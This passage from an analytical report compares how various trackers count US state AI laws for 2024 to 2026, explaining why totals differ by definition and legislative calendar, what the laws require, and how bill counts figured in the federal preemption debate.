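The legislative calendar is a bigger problem for that comparison. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. On the AI Index's maps, these four states gained 31 laws in 2025. Without them, the 2025 total is about 120, below the 131 laws passed in 2024. The 15% rise in 2025 therefore came entirely from states that had no regular session the year before.

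Seven states had no AI-related laws through 2024. One of them, Montana, passed 8 in 2025, and only Missouri and Rhode Island were still at zero at the end of that year. Missouri's zero may partly reflect a weak search, because the link for Missouri in the 2025 edition's appendix leads to a general page about the legislative branch instead of a bill database. Missouri also may not stay at zero, since Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that its legislature sent an AI bill, SB 1019, to the governor in 2026.

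### Other trackers

Several other organisations count state AI laws, and their totals for the same year differ widely. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives 99 laws for 2024 and 144 for 2025, though the firm's tracker page has 145 for 2025. MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly to include task forces that study AI, budget items that encourage AI investment, autonomous vehicles and facial recognition, whether or not a law contains the phrase "artificial intelligence".

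Despite its broad definition, MultiState's count is lower than the AI Index's in both years, probably because a phrase search also picks up laws that mention AI only in passing, which someone sorting bills by subject would leave out. The 2024 figures give a rough idea of how many such laws the AI Index counted. Even if it counted every law on MultiState's list, at least 32 of its 131 laws, or about a quarter, were not on that list.

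The choice of tracker affects the growth rate even more than the count. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of state AI laws grew by 15% according to the AI Index and by 45% according to MultiState.

A third count comes from the Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU). *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by the center's director, Brennen (2026), lists 159 AI laws for 2025 and, separately, 37 laws on data centres. Counting those as AI laws would raise the total to 196. Both groups fall within the wider field of state technology law. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) counted 345 state technology laws that year.

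The highest count is from Consumer Federation of America (2025), which found 219 AI bills signed into law by mid-September 2025. It named Georgia among the leading states, but the AI Index's maps show 3 laws there through 2024 and 3 through 2025, so the AI Index apparently found no new ones in 2025. Brennen counted 46 states that enacted AI laws in 2025, while the maps show an increase in only 41.

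Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* gives one of the lower counts, about 100 measures that 38 states enacted or adopted in 2025. It cites the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association of the legislatures. The figure is probably from mid-year, because Brennen counted 39 states with new AI laws by 1 July. The word "adopted" suggests that it includes resolutions, which usually don't have the force of law. For 2024, Built In's *State AI Regulations* quotes a count of 113 laws from the Business Software Association, a trade group, without a definition.

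| Counter | 2024 | 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index (Stanford HAI) | 131 | 150 | Laws containing "artificial intelligence"; the 2024 search also added laws from MultiState |
| MultiState | 99 | 144 | Laws related to AI by subject, broadly defined |
| NYU (Brennen) | – | 159 | AI laws, without 37 laws on data centres |
| Business Software Association (Built In) | 113 | – | "AI-related laws" |
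| Consumer Federation of America | – | 219 by September | AI bills signed into law |
| NCSL (Cato Institute) | – | about 100 | Measures enacted or adopted, probably to mid-year |

Totals over several years differ even more. In its *State-Level Digital Transformation Policy Scan* (2024), Georgetown University's Beeck Center found 126 AI laws that states and territories had enacted between 2019 and November 2024. The AI Index lists 180 for 2023 and 2024 alone. The Beeck Center works on digital government, so it may have looked for different laws.

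Colorado shows how much the count depends on the definition. CAID (2026), which tracks the state's AI legislation, lists 108 AI-related bills, but only 38 have AI as their primary subject, and 13 of those became law. Someone could therefore cite either 108 or 13 for Colorado, depending on whether they wanted a large or small number.

Smaller counting rules also affect the totals slightly. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that its 2025 list includes two Virginia laws from 2024 because the firm assigns them to the legislative session, not the calendar year. New York often passes a single law through a pair of matching bills, one in each chamber, which MultiState counts as two bills introduced but one law enacted.

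### What the state laws do

MultiState sorted its 144 laws for 2025 by what they require. The largest group, 67 laws, restricts deepfakes. Another 27 impose no obligations and do things like set up a study group, and 22 apply only to the public sector. California, for example, requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report. The remaining 28 laws, about a fifth of the total, place specific obligations on private companies that develop or use AI, and most of those are narrow. Nevada's AB 325, for example, bars utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency.

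The best-known broad law is Colorado's AI Act of 2024. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring and housing, and to carry out regular impact assessments. Consumers would have been able to appeal decisions made with AI. The law never took effect in that form. The legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026 and then, in the second quarter of 2026, passed a replacement that repeals and re-enacts the framework, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Brennen describes the new version as significantly narrower.

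Colorado delayed its AI act and then replaced it with a weaker one, which could raise the count. The original act adds one law in 2024, the delay could add one in 2025, and the replacement could add one in 2026, provided each text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". The AI Index removes repealed laws from its global count but gives no such rule for state laws, so all three might stay in the total.

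The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act drew attention as a sweeping proposal, but legislators removed most of the obligations for private companies before passing it. The final act keeps some transparency duties and bans certain uses, such as encouraging self-harm or intentionally discriminating against a protected group. Under the act, an unequal effect on different groups is not enough to prove intent to discriminate.

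Montana's Right to Compute Act mainly restricts the government. It protects the right to own and use computing resources, including AI tools, for lawful purposes, and any limits must be narrow and serve a compelling government interest. But it also requires companies that use AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that lets a human override the system.

Some of the state laws counted have little to do with AI. A 2024 Massachusetts act provides $1.26 billion for information technology, cybersecurity and broadband, of which $25 million, or 2%, is for AI and machine learning in state government. Stanford HAI's examples for that year also include a New York act that requires social media companies to publish their terms of service. The 2025 edition's description of it does not mention AI.

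Tennessee passed both a very strict AI law and a very mild one in its 2026 session. According to Engine, a group that speaks for technology startups and opposes the strict law, SB 1493 makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to do certain things, including providing emotional support. The mild law, SB 1700, orders a study of chatbot regulation.

### Bills proposed and laws passed

Public debate often cites the number of AI-related bills, which is much larger than the number of laws. Of the AI-related bills proposed in Congress in 2024, just under 2% passed. By MultiState's count, state legislators introduced 1,208 such bills in 2025 and enacted 144. The number of state bills almost doubled from 634 in 2024, while the number of laws rose by 45%, so the share that passed fell from 16% to 12%.

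A pass rate can be low partly because some bills are still pending rather than rejected. In 2026, 44 states began the second year of a two-year session, and 23 of them let unfinished bills carry over, so a bill from 2025 could still become law there in 2026. Low pass rates are also normal. According to MultiState, fewer than 15% of state bills on any subject become law on average.

The difference between bills and laws became important in the dispute over federal preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. In May 2025, the House of Representatives approved a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

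Supporters of preemption have often cited counts of proposed bills. A Lawfare article (2025) warned that legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, almost eight a day. Adam Thierer told Congress that more than 1,000 pending bills made the danger of a confusing patchwork "real" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", used a figure of 1,200. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* compares that figure with MultiState's counts from November 2025, which show 136 bills that states had enacted and 26 that regulated AI companies, about 2% of the 1,200.

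The Consumer Federation of America replied similarly, noting that Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, had described only a few dozen of the 1,000 bills as substantive regulation. It also pointed out that 136 of the 219 enacted laws it counted, or 62%, came from states that Trump won in 2024, while the administration has blamed "woke" laws in Democratic states.

The number of bills shows how interested legislators are, and companies have to track bills that might pass. But it is a badly inflated measure of the legal burden. The number of laws is a better measure, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because whether the laws form a patchwork depends on whether they conflict. Dozens of similar deepfake laws could be easier to comply with than two incompatible laws on AI in hiring. Thierer also argues that some states influence the national market far more than others.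 One strict law in California could therefore matter more to a developer than ten elsewhere.

### The count in 2026

In the first half of 2026, the number of AI-related bills rose from the year before, while the number of laws passed fell. By March, legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI-related bills, more than in all of 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). Plural (2026), a company that tracks legislation, counted 6 new AI laws in mid-March and 25 in early April. By 1 July, Brennen had counted 109, compared with 121 on the same date in 2025.

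Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states that passed AI laws, which fell from 39 by mid-2025 to 29 by mid-2026. Legislative calendars explain part of this drop, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota passed AI laws in 2025 but had no regular session in 2026. These states probably account for four of the ten. They may also account for the whole drop in the number of laws, since the AI Index counted 31 AI laws in those states in 2025, and the total by mid-2026 was only 12 lower than a year earlier. The two trackers use different definitions, but the states that met in both years probably passed more AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025.

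Federal pressure may have had more influence on the subjects of the new laws. The December order exempted child safety and data centres from its push to preempt state AI laws. States enacted laws in both areas, with 14 on companion chatbots (most of them modelled on 2025 laws in California and New York) and 28 on data centres. Brennen notes that both subjects would probably have attracted attention without the order.

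The July figure leaves out most of California's AI laws for the year. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported in mid-September that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits but had not yet decided on others. One of the undecided bills, SB 947, would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. By 1 December, California had enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, and Illinois had passed a law requiring outside audits of some large AI developers, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Jones gives no national total.

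States enacted 38 AI laws after 1 July in 2025, according to the NYU figures. The same number in 2026 would bring the full-year total to roughly 147, down from 159 in 2025. The main uncertainty is how many of California's remaining bills Newsom signed. The NYU center usually publishes its annual count in December.
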